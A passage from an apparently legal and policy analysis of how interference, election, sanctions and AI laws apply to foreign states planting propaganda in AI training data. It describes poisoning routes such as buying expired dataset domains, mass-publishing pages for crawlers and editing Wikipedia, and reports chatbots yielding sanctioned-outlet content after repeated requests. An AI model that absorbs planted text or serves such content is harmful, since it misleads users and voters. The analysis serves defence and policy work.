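A more ambitious argument relies on the offences that do not require access. The American Act also punishes someone who knowingly transmits information and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. French law prohibits fraudulently introducing data into a processing system. Perhaps a publisher who writes pages specifically to corrupt a corpus does one of these things when a crawler collects the pages.

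The 2006 English case *DPP v Lennon* gives this argument some support. A teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer to overwhelm its server. The defence argued that anyone who runs an email server consents to receiving emails. The High Court held that this consent doesn't extend to emails sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a developer who runs a crawler might consent to collecting ordinary pages, including bad ones, but not pages written to sabotage its model.

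The analogy is imperfect because Lennon sent the messages to a particular server, while a web publisher waits for visitors and the developer chooses which pages to train on. Prosecutors would also have to show damage. This is easier with a backdoor than with a false opinion, so they would be wise to test the theory on a backdoor first. Extending the theory to propaganda would mean bringing hacking charges over disputes about what is true.

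In the insertion case, an official who edits Wikipedia under a false name may break the site's rules without committing a computer crime, because Wikipedia invites people to edit. American courts have become reluctant to treat misuse of permitted access as hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was improper. Stealing another editor's password is clearly an offence, and some American courts might also treat it as an offence to return under a new name after being expressly banned from the site.

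An attacker can also manipulate training data without a break-in by buying expired domains. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and developers download the pages themselves. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain and puts new text there, later users receive something different from what the dataset's compilers saw. This looks much like tampering with a supplier's data, but the attacker has bought the domain lawfully. The interference offences may cover it as deception, but computer-crime law probably doesn't unless a court accepts the argument from *Lennon*.

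### Prosecutions and guidance so far

No reported prosecution appears to have involved text planted in AI training data. The early interference cases involved more traditional conduct. Kangs Solicitors' *The National Security Act 2023* (2024) describes charges against three people in Britain for assisting a foreign intelligence service and for foreign interference. The interference charge concerned forced entry to a home.

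Official guidance on data poisoning is technical. In May 2025 the American agency CISA and partner agencies, including those of Britain and Australia, published advice on securing the data used to train AI systems. They warned developers about poisoned web-scale datasets and expired domains, and recommended checking where data comes from and whether anyone has changed it. They did not say which kinds of data poisoning are crimes, which leaves prosecutors without an official view on whether a computer-crime offence can be committed against a developer's crawler.

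The table below assumes that prosecutors can prove the link to a foreign state and the required state of mind, and that the court has jurisdiction. It leaves out offences that apply only to elections, including separate provisions in the British Act.

| Law | Intrusion | Insertion | Covert publishing | Open state media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: National Security Act 2023 | Covered if aimed at British politics or interests | Covered on the same condition | Probably covered; the disguise or falsehood must be material | Only knowing falsehoods |
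| Australia: Criminal Code, Division 92 | Covered if the aim is political or harms national security | Covered on the same condition | Covered on the same condition | Only if deceptive |
| Canada: 2024 offences | Covered, even without a political aim | Covered if aimed at Canadian politics | Covered if aimed at Canadian politics | Only if deceptive |
| Singapore: 2021 Act | Uncertain; computer-crime law fits better | Covered if against the public interest | Covered if against the public interest | Not covered if open and attributable |
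| France: law of July 2024 | Heavier penalties for the hacking | Duty to declare; no general offence | Duty to declare; no general offence | At most a duty to declare |
| United States: FARA and section 951 | Section 951, if an agent works in the country | Only if an agent works in the country | Only if an agent works in the country | Registration for agents in the country |
| United States: conspiracy to defraud | Possible | Possible | Possible, if the aim was to deceive officials | Unlikely |
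| Computer-crime laws | Covered | Only with a stolen account or perhaps after a ban | Not unauthorised access; damage theory untested | Not covered |

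## Applying election law

Election law mainly regulates money, advertising, and deceptive or corrupt conduct towards voters. Spending rules fit text planted in training data badly, because websites are cheap and their cost is a poor guide to their effect on a model. Advertising rules are designed for messages that somebody pays to put in front of voters, but a crawler collects a page for free and a chatbot may reword it years later. Rules against deceiving voters fit better because they depend on the text's content, but most cover only a few kinds of lie, such as a false polling date.

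### Is paying for crawler text an "expenditure"?

52 U.S.C. § 30121 forbids foreign nationals to make contributions or expenditures in connection with American elections. The term "foreign nationals" covers foreign governments and companies as well as individuals, so it would include a Russian ministry, TigerWeb and TigerWeb's staff.

An expenditure is a payment, or a gift of anything of value, made "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* of February 2021. Paying a contractor to publish a million pages is plainly a payment, but whether it is banned depends on the pages' content, because the courts have read the ban narrowly.

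In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, held that the ban on foreign election spending covers express advocacy but not issue advocacy. Express advocacy urges people, explicitly or in equivalent words, to vote for or against a particular candidate. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* complains that foreign governments can now secretly spend millions if they avoid phrases such as "Vote for Clinton". A dictator's cronies could also legally pay for months of advertisements calling a candidate a communist monster, an example from Martin's *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy* (2026).

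The ban therefore doesn't cover an article urging Americans to stop arming Ukraine, regardless of what it cost or who paid for it. It does cover an article that tells readers to vote against a named senator, even if only crawlers visit the page, because the test is how a reasonable person would understand the words. But this means the ban covers the text that is least useful to a propagandist. Developers generally train chatbots not to endorse candidates, so a thousand pages saying "vote for Smith" may achieve little. A false story about Smith's opponent could do more, and it may contain no express advocacy.

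Election law may cover only a small part of an interference operation, as the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign shows. In 2019 a lawyer for Concord, the company accused of funding the agency, argued that at most about $2,900 of advertisements and $1,800 of rallies could count as express advocacy (The Washington Times, 2019). Prosecutors had alleged spending of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This was the defence's own count, but even a count several times higher would leave out most of the operation.

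The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the ban in civil cases, never settled the question. Its lawyers concluded that it had jurisdiction over Russia and recommended finding reason to believe that Russia and the agency had made prohibited expenditures, but advised against going further. The commissioners split 3–3, then voted 4–2 to dismiss the allegations against both as a matter of discretion. The FEC's *MUR #7274* shows that the tied vote was on a package of 15 proposals, several of them aimed at Donald Trump's campaign, so the tie doesn't show that three commissioners thought the online propaganda was lawful. One commissioner later wrote that they had been persuaded there was reason to believe Russia had violated the law.

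In *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a 2006 rule, the "internet exemption", that frees online messages from some campaign rules unless someone paid to place them on another person's site. The Pravda network's articles would qualify because the network publishes them on its own sites. But the foreign-spending ban applies to expenditures of any kind, so the exemption probably wouldn't protect a payment to the contractor who produced the articles.

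Congress might be able to widen the ban. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* points out that Kavanaugh left open whether a ban on foreign issue advocacy would be constitutional. Martin thinks some restrictions would be, but opposes a complete ban. Martin argues that Americans have a right to hear foreign speech, and a survey for the article suggested that many may use it when deciding how to vote. Martin prefers spending limits and disclosure. Neither would do much to prevent the manipulation of training data, because publishing many machine-translated pages could cost less than almost any spending limit, and disclosure labels, like FARA notices, may not be collected with the text.

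A White House (2025) order also refers to "loopholes in the law's interpretation", but its examples are money passed through intermediaries and spending on ballot initiatives.

### Executive Order 13848

The American rule that fits best is a sanctions order, *Executive Order 13848* (Federal Register, 2018). It defines foreign interference as covert, fraudulent, deceptive or unlawful actions or attempted actions by a foreign government or its agents, with the purpose or effect of influencing a federal election or undermining confidence in it. An action is covert if the government apparently intends to hide its role.

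The definition doesn't require express advocacy, a minimum sum or a campaign period. It would cover a foreign state that tried to turn American voters against a party by secretly running websites, using false accounts on Wikipedia or breaking into a data supplier. It would not cover a state broadcaster publishing under its own name, unless the broadcaster did something deceptive or unlawful. The Treasury still has to connect the conduct to a foreign government and to an American election, which is harder when a network covers dozens of countries and most of its articles are about the war in Ukraine.

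The order freezes the American assets of people and companies the Treasury lists. On 31 December 2024 the Treasury used it against the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation it accused of running at least 100 fake news sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

The order depends on a national emergency that the president must renew every year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026), dated 31 August, extended it for a year beyond 12 September 2026. The order also requires the director of national intelligence to assess foreign interference within 45 days after each federal election, so the deadline for the midterms of 3 November 2026 is 18 December. That assessment could cover the fake video about James Talarico, but it is poorly suited to text planted in 2026 for models that don't exist yet.

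### The EU's limit on foreign sponsors

The European Union's regulation on political advertising (2024/900) has a broader definition than the American ban. It covers messages spread by any means that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation, even if they don't mention a candidate. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting political advertising*, the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

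Under Article 5, in the three months before a vote, companies may sell advertising services relating to that vote only to EU citizens, foreign residents with a right to vote in it, and EU-based companies that are not under foreign control. The seller's location doesn't matter if the advertisement circulates in the EU. A firm in Crimea that published articles about a Latvian party for a Russian ministry could therefore break the rule.

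But the limit on foreign sponsors covers only paid services, so it doesn't apply if the ministry's own staff run the websites. According to the regulation's recitals (its explanatory preamble), only the chapter on targeting applies to such in-house work. That chapter covers the use of personal data to choose an audience, which publishing for crawlers doesn't involve. The regulation therefore treats outsourced propaganda more strictly than the same propaganda made inside a ministry, which seems odd.

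A contractor may also not count as a provider of political advertising if it provides only ancillary services, such as computer services or graphic design, and has no direct influence on the content. This exception might cover TigerWeb if it supplied only technical support, as the old portals suggested.

For text planted on other people's sites, the disclosure rules exclude posts that users upload without payment but include posts that a third party has paid them to upload, so the rules would more easily cover a paid Wikipedia editor than a volunteer.

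State media have a separate exemption for editorial content, unless a third party pays specifically for an item. RT could try to rely on this exemption, but the Pravda network would find that harder. Software copies its articles and nobody checks them, so it is doubtful that anyone exercises editorial responsibility over them.

### Election offences in Britain

Britain's *National Security Act 2023, Section 16* (2023) raises the maximum sentence for existing election offences if the offender's conduct meets the Act's foreign-power condition, but it creates no new offence. *National Security Act 2023, Schedule 1* (2023) lists these offences, including bribery, false declarations about donations and undue influence, each punishable by up to four years in prison.

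Undue influence is the most relevant offence, because since 2022 it has included acts designed to deceive a voter about how an election is run. An operator who planted pages with the wrong registration deadline in order to stop people voting could be guilty. Articles about corruption in Ukraine would not qualify, even if they were false.

British law also prohibits false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but that offence is not on the 2023 list. Section 16 would therefore not increase the sentence if a foreign state smeared a candidate in text meant for chatbots, though prosecutors could still consider the general interference offence.

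The list does include unlawful campaign spending, which carries up to two years in prison. Foreign campaigners may spend no more than £700 on material intended to influence voters during a regulated period, which for a general election is the year before the vote. A public web page can count as such material, but only if it can reasonably be regarded as intended to help or harm parties or candidates.

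Schedule 1 also removes the usual one-year time limit for prosecuting offences under the main election statute when the foreign-power condition is met. This helps with manipulation that takes years to have an effect. If someone planted a false voting deadline in 2026 and a chatbot repeated it in 2029, prosecutors could still bring charges.

### Published in 2026, voted on in 2029

Suppose that on 10 March 2026 a foreign state's contractor publishes an article claiming that arms companies bribe supporters of Ukraine in Washington, London and Brussels. The article names no politicians. Common Crawl collects it in January 2027, and the contractor takes down its website in December 2027. In May 2028 a company releases a model trained on the article. Americans vote on 7 November 2028, EU citizens elect the European Parliament in June 2029, and Britain holds its general election in, say, August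 2029.

| Rule | When it applies | The article of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign-spending ban: expenditures | At any time | Outside: it doesn't urge a vote for or against a candidate |
| US foreign-spending ban: "electioneering communications" | On broadcast, cable or satellite, from 8 September 2028 for the general election | Outside: wrong date and wrong medium |
| Executive Order 13848 | At any time, for federal elections | Covered if the state hid its role and the purpose or effect was to influence an election |
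| EU limit on foreign sponsors | From March 2029 | Outside: the contractor's service ended in 2027 |
| British limit on foreign campaign spending | From August 2028 | Outside: the contractor finished work before then |
| British undue influence | No fixed period | Outside: it doesn't deceive anyone about how the election is run |

If the contractor published the same article in May 2029 and a chatbot found it through live search, the date would no longer be a defence under the European and British rules. These rules are therefore better suited to addressing manipulation of retrieval than of training data.

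Leaving the site online until 2029 could also put the contractor's conduct within the period the European regulation covers, because the regulation applies to dissemination as well as publication. But once a model has learned from the page, the operator can delete the page without losing its effect on the model.

The definition of political advertising adds to the timing problem. Under the recitals, officials deciding whether a message was designed to influence a vote must consider the circumstances when it was published or disseminated, not only its later impact. In March 2026, no campaign for the 2029 elections has begun, and a chatbot's behaviour three years later would be weak evidence of the contractor's intent.

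Legislators could lengthen the period, and the EU regulation allows member states to set stricter rules. But the period would have to last about three years to cover training. With local, national and European elections, it would rarely end, so the rule would restrict foreign political speech almost permanently.

### Latvia's election of October 2026

For Latvia's election on 3 October 2026, the EU limit on foreign sponsors applied from early July. During the election, over a third of the Russian-language chatbot answers that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues analysed cited hostile-state sources, but little of this appears to breach the limit.

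Most of those citations led to openly Russian media and institutions. The media could claim the editorial exemption, and institutions writing for their own websites had not bought an advertising service. The regulation also exempts official public information, but only from EU institutions and member states, so a Russian ministry could not use that exemption. The ministry would not need it if its page was not designed to influence the Latvian vote. The AI companies also did not become advertisers by citing these pages, unless somebody paid them to.

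The covert Pravda network is a better candidate, although it supplied very few of the citations. An investigator would need evidence of payment and articles about the election that were published or kept online for a foreign client after early July. Because pretraining is slow, the three-month rule could realistically apply only to what the assistants retrieved.

Even a rule that isn't limited to a campaign period, like the American sanctions order, would not have changed the result much, because most of the sources were not covert.

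### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further than any of these rules. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who reported no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. The court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released intelligence files describing a coordinated online campaign. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

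The court held that opaque use of digital technology and AI had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage, and that the campaign's funding had not been transparent. In principle, a court could rely on the same grounds if planted text distorted a chatbot's answers, again without attributing the manipulation to a state.

Critics attacked both the evidence and the remedy. Elena Lasconi, the liberal who had reached the run-off against Georgescu, said that the court had trampled on democracy. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, accused the court of acting on an intelligence agency's "flimsy suspicions". The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to a payment by the National Liberal Party, which apparently hadn't intended to help Georgescu. The report doesn't rule out Russian involvement, but it shows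 how risky it is to infer a foreign operation from coordinated activity online.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted in January 2025 that courts may need the power to annul elections, but said they should use it only in exceptional cases. It said courts should not rely on classified intelligence alone, and violations should be serious enough to have affected the result. That standard would be hard to meet in a case about training data, because the challenger would have to show that planted text changed a model, that voters relied on the model's answers, and that enough of them voted differently to affect the result.

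Annulment would also be an unusually poor remedy, because people might well still be using the same poisoned model when the country voted again. Romania held its new election in May 2025, five months after annulling the first.

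## Applying AI regulation and platform rules

AI regulation and platform rules mostly apply to the company whose model or service passes the planted text on to users, whereas interference offences and election law apply to the state that plants it or the people who work for that state. This has a practical advantage, since regulators in Brussels can fine OpenAI but can do little to a web company in Crimea, and they don't have to attribute anything to a state. However, these rules don't make it unlawful to plant the text. At most, they require the company to look for it and limit the harm.

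### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions data poisoning by name. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set".

Those words clearly cover hackers who rewrite a supplier's archive. They might also cover someone who publishes text for crawlers to collect, because they refer to manipulating the data, not to breaking in. This wider reading seems better, since a medical system trained on poisoned data is equally dangerous however the data got in. A developer could object that the same paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, and nobody needs authorisation to publish a web page. Open state media would probably fall outside both readings, because a broadcaster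 that publishes news isn't attacking anyone's data.

A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, though. The Act reserves that label for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and for the safety components of certain products. One high-risk category, quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or the way people vote. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT to influence elections, even if planted text causes it to do so.

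Article 15 does not apply yet either. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once it applies, a company that builds a tool for asylum officers on someone else's language model will have to guard against poisoning in training data it has never seen. The model's developer must give that company technical documentation but does not have to share the data.

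General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models must comply by August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the Commission's template, the summary must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much text the developer's own crawlers took from each. A Pravda site with 40,000 archived pages would almost certainly make the list, because most domains are tiny and Common Crawl's monthly releases average fewer than a hundred pages per domain. But a developer who takes its text from a public archive such as Common Crawl has to name only the archive, so the summary would not show whether Pravda sites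 were included.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act's preamble lists harm to democratic processes among the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1 405B, the model that reproduced RT's article about American laboratories, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The largest Olmo 3 model took roughly a tenth of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token.

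The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The European Partnership for Democracy points out that a regulator would have to prove that the system caused significant harm. The ban applies to those who supply or use the system, so it doesn't cover someone who only publishes web pages.

### What the Code of Practice leaves out

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet the duties for general-purpose models. The code names four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess. One is "harmful manipulation", which it defines as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

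This definition mainly addresses people who use a persuasive model to manipulate others. In the grooming cases, somebody manipulates the model, which may then repeat a falsehood without being especially persuasive. A regulator could argue that a model full of propaganda "enables" the distortion of beliefs. But the definition emphasises greater persuasive ability, particularly over long conversations, and a model doesn't become more persuasive by learning a false story about a Ukrainian town.

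The Code's security commitments are more useful in cases of intrusion. Most of them concern the theft of model weights, but the safeguards against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. Signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Code is much less useful against text that was already false when a crawler collected it, although it suggests filtering and cleaning training data as a safety measure.

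The European Partnership for Democracy finds the Code too vague about democracy and wants a separate risk category for "civic discourse and electoral processes". This would improve the Code, but nearly all the threats the group wants to add are uses of AI, such as deepfakes, voice cloning and forged election records. Even then, the Code would mention planted training data only indirectly, through proposals that developers document their data sources and that models give priority to verified, non-partisan sources in civic uses.

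Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did. Meta must still comply with the Act but may choose how.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, not AI models. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to elections and civic discourse (Article 34) and take reasonable steps to reduce them (Article 35). Legal content can also pose these risks, so a company may have to consider openly published state media as well as covert sites. Article 34 also requires companies to examine the "intentional manipulation of their service", a phrase that fits a propaganda network's attempts to get its content into chatbot answers fairly well.

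Until August 2026 it was unclear whether these duties covered ChatGPT. To count as a search engine under the DSA, a service has to give people access to more or less the whole web. ChatGPT can do that, but it writes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the classification should depend on what the service does, and noted that ChatGPT's search feature already had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. In February the Commission hoped to finish its review by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026).

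The European Commission did not designate ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" until 31 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gave ChatGPT until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service in this tier. The additional duties therefore do not yet apply in December 2026, and they did not apply during Latvia's election, which was held about five weeks after the designation and three months before the deadline.

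Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says it covers retrieval but not "the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read it as not separating the two. They add that Article 34 covers "related systems", which could include the chat function. They also say the risk assessment can examine everything from training data to the ranking of results.

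The disagreement affects whether OpenAI must assess answers that ChatGPT gives from memory. Stan's reading excludes those answers, although OpenAI should still have to consider planted training data because training can influence how a model searches. OpenAI would have to assess a false story that ChatGPT looks up but could ignore the same story if ChatGPT repeated it from memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading avoids this odd result and better fits the reference to related systems, but the Commission has not yet had to choose between the two readings.

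Stan also notes that the platform label would have protected OpenAI from liability. Companies that host other people's posts are generally not liable for illegal ones until they know about them. That protection makes sense for a forum but would be generous for a company whose own model writes the text.

The designation should also make evidence easier to get. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate Google's AI Overviews. Researchers could ask for ChatGPT's retrieval logs. Asking for the training corpus would be more ambitious, and OpenAI would probably object that it is a trade secret.

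Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Grok is built into X. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Grok already faces an investigation under the DSA, where fines can reach 6% of global revenue. Claude and Mistral's assistant are not in the top tier. Because the threshold depends on the number of users, a smaller chatbot may have fewer duties than ChatGPT even if it repeats more propaganda.

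The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) promises a DSA protocol for "swift reactions" to large information operations. The protocol could help if a covert network flooded search results in the week before a vote, but it would do little about text used to train a model two years earlier, since no company can retrain a large model in a week.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 lists the foreign-interference offence in the National Security Act as a "priority" offence. Social media companies must therefore take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering content that amounts to the offence, and search services must minimise the risk of people encountering it. Ofcom, the regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In November 2024, Ofcom told companies that AI tools that search several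 websites count as search services.

Unlike the DSA, the British Act makes a company's duty depend on a criminal offence. The company has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of that offence, including the link to a foreign power and the operator's state of mind. For a Pravda article, it could cite VIGINUM's findings and the EU's listing of TigerWeb. It would have much less evidence for an unknown site that looks like a local newspaper. An article published under RT's own name would rarely qualify without evidence of a knowing lie.

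The Act also applies to what people encounter on a service, not to what a developer collects for training. As Parliament passed it in 2023, it largely excludes chatbots unless the service lets people search the web or share content with one another.

### Does a chatbot that quotes RT break the EU's broadcasting bans?

In March 2022 the EU banned "operators" from broadcasting the content of RT and Sputnik, and from enabling, facilitating or otherwise contributing to its broadcast. It has since extended the ban to more outlets. In May 2025 it added a nearly identical ban, Article 2c, to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), which deals with Russia's destabilising activities. Article 2c applies to outlets that the Council lists in a separate annex.

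Both bans mention cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms, but not chatbots. In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked several chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

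#### The case for a breach

A judgment of July 2026 makes it hard for an AI company to deny that it is an "operator". The case concerned three people in Germany who had allegedly posted RT videos on four occasions on a blog funded by donations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) held that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making such content available to the public, regardless of whether they make a profit, how much they publish or for how long. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) noted in its press release that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

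The Commission interprets "broadcasting" equally broadly. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it says the term covers distributing any type of content to an audience by any means, and that the ban applies to search engines. ISD, the think tank that published Maristany de las Casas's audit, notes that Google had to restrict search results from Russian state media. If Google may not show a link to RT, it is hard to see why a chatbot may show both the link and the text. Meta AI's refusals also suggest that chatbots can technically comply.

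#### The case against

The judges decided who counts as an operator but did not define broadcasting, and the defendants were people accused of choosing to post particular videos. The broad definition of broadcasting comes from the Commission's answers, which the judges described as not legally binding. An AI company could also argue that a private reply to one user is not a broadcast. That argument is weak because a search engine also returns results to one person at a time.

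A better argument is that the bans cover only content "by" the listed outlets. A word-for-word passage from RT is RT's content, but a short summary may not be. A claim the model learned from many sources and rephrased almost certainly isn't. The Demos audit contains a similar example involving another sanctioned organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Nilsson-Julien reports that a Mistral model supported claims about President Zelenskyy's cryptomining ventures and cited the foundation's alleged months-long investigation. The answer spread the foundation's story, but largely in the model's own words.

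The Commission also accepts that journalists may use extracts to inform people objectively about what the banned outlets publish. A chatbot does something similar when it quotes RT to explain the Kremlin's position and identifies RT as a sanctioned state outlet, but not when it lists the day's RT headlines on request.

The penalties are a further reason for caution. In Germany a breach carries three months to five years in prison, with a minimum of one year for people who act professionally, and courts usually interpret criminal provisions narrowly. The regulation behind the 2022 ban also protects anyone who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that they were breaking it. This would help a developer whose model reproduces an RT article learned from an unmarked copy on a blog. It would help much less with live links to RT's own website, especially now that RSF has published its tests.

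#### Where the line probably falls

Live links to a banned outlet's site and long excerpts from it probably breach the bans, but paraphrases of what a model learned in training probably don't. It is less clear whether the bans cover articles a model has memorised. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies under copyright law, and that OpenAI was responsible for the output even though a user had asked for it. If courts applied the same reasoning to sanctions, a company could breach them by offering the public a chatbot that can recite an RT article.

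Training on RT's articles does not by itself make them available to the public, but publishing a corpus that contains them might. FineWeb is free to download and contains millions of pages from Russian state media. Under a literal reading, the ban could apply to anyone who offers such a corpus to the public in the EU. No authority appears to have applied it this way, and doing so would be a poor use of the law because researchers need open corpora to find propaganda.

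The bans cover only some of the Pravda network's content. The Commission says they apply to new domains used to get around them, and an RT article is still RT's content when a Pravda site copies it. But the network takes most of its material from Telegram channels, and the bans cover those posts only if they come from a listed outlet.

Enforcement is a problem even on ordinary platforms. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) found that sanctioned entities were thriving on the largest ones. RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks, but the DSA's duties on those risks don't apply to ChatGPT until January 2027. The broadcasting bans already apply, so national authorities would not have to wait to enforce them.

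### Private rules

Companies and volunteer communities can act faster than regulators and on weaker evidence. But each can enforce its rules only on its own service, and none can keep a page out of every training dataset.

| Rules | Intrusion | Insertion | Covert publishing | Open state media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: coordinated inauthentic behaviour | No | Fake accounts on Meta's platforms | Accounts that promote the sites | Only if it also acts covertly |
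| Google: news and spam policies | No | Rarely | Yes, within Google's products | Only if it breaks the spam rules |
| Wikipedia: sourcing and paid editing | No | Yes | Links to the sites | Citations, if editors have rejected the outlet |
| Common Crawl | No | No | No | No |
| AI companies: usage policies | Only if the hackers use the product | Only if the operators use the product | Only if the operators use the product | Only if the outlet uses the product |

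Meta's policy targets networks of accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. It applies to the deception, not the content, so Meta can remove fake accounts that share Pravda links even if the articles are true. The articles themselves are on servers Meta doesn't control. In September 2024 Meta also banned RT and Rossiya Segodnya, which owns Sputnik, from its platforms worldwide because of covert interference, not because they were openly state-owned.

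Google's rules come closer to addressing the core of the Pravda operation. Its spam policies prohibit "scaled content abuse", or producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. Google's examples include copying content from other sites and translating it automatically. Google can apply this rule without knowing who runs a site or whether a state is paying for it. Separate policies require sites in Google's news products to be open about who publishes them, and Google has used these policies to exclude more than a thousand Glassbridge sites. But other companies' crawlers can still collect pages that Google removes from its results.

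Wikipedia's disclosure and sourcing rules both defend against insertion. The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use require anyone who edits for pay to disclose their employer and client, so an official who secretly rewrites articles as part of the job breaks the rules. Volunteers can block the account without proving which government is responsible. The sourcing rules apply even when an editor has acted honestly. English Wikipedia's editors, for example, have "deprecated" RT and Sputnik, meaning people should generally not cite them as sources of fact.

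However, the editors of each Wikipedia language edition decide which sources to trust. Most of the known Pravda links are on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, where the English decisions don't apply. Wikipedia also regularly publishes complete copies of its text, so an edit that volunteers reverse within a day can still end up in a training corpus if it was live when the copy was made.

Common Crawl does the least to control what enters training data. Its crawler respects robots.txt, so a site's owner can keep it out, but a government can't use robots.txt to block someone else's site. The crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, but a site can be prominent without being honest. Baack found that the organisation deliberately leaves filtering to the archive's users. This is defensible for a small nonprofit that also serves researchers who study propaganda, but it means that Common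 Crawl's terms govern the people who download the text rather than those who wrote it.

AI companies' usage policies cover very little of the problem because they apply to customers, and a publisher doesn't need an account for a crawler to collect its articles. OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for election interference, and Anthropic prohibits influence operations. Both companies publish reports on accounts they have closed. If TigerWeb used ChatGPT to translate its articles, OpenAI could ban it. But the Pravda network could do all its work with a Telegram scraper and ordinary translation software.

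Even operators who do use AI can avoid the companies' services. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a network of fake news sites linked to John Mark Dougan, was writing articles with modified copies of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. Meta's licence prohibits disinformation, but Meta has no account to close when a model runs on someone else's servers. The threat reports miss such operations for the same reason, so an operation's absence from them is not evidence that it has left training data alone.

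A company could try to apply its terms to everyone whose pages it collects, but a website's owner does not agree to a contract merely because a crawler visits. The company has far more control over its own crawler and training data.

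## Choosing a response: sanctions, filtering and proposed international rules

On 15 July 2025 the EU froze the assets of TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, because of the Pravda network. The asset freeze is the closest precedent for punishing someone who plants text that AI models may learn from, although the EU didn't mention AI in its official reasons.

### The TigerWeb listing

The EU used a sanctions regime it had created in October 2024 against Russia's "destabilising activities". The Council of the European Union may list anyone who is involved in, supports or facilitates Russian government policies that threaten democracy, stability or security in the EU or elsewhere. The policies must work through at least one of several specified means, which include "information manipulation and interference". A listing freezes the target's assets in the EU and bars anyone there from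 giving it money or other economic resources. Listed individuals also cannot enter the EU.

This criterion is much easier to meet than the effective control test. The policy must be attributable to Russia, but the company only has to help carry it out.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) gives the reasons for the listing. Shevchenko's entry describes a web developer whose company runs "Portal Kombat", the French name for the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian content and targets Western countries. TigerWeb's entry is almost the same. It adds that the company is "involved in the implementation" of Russian policy but names no contract, payment or official. The Council may have evidence that it didn't publish, or it may have inferred the link to Russian policy from the network's content.

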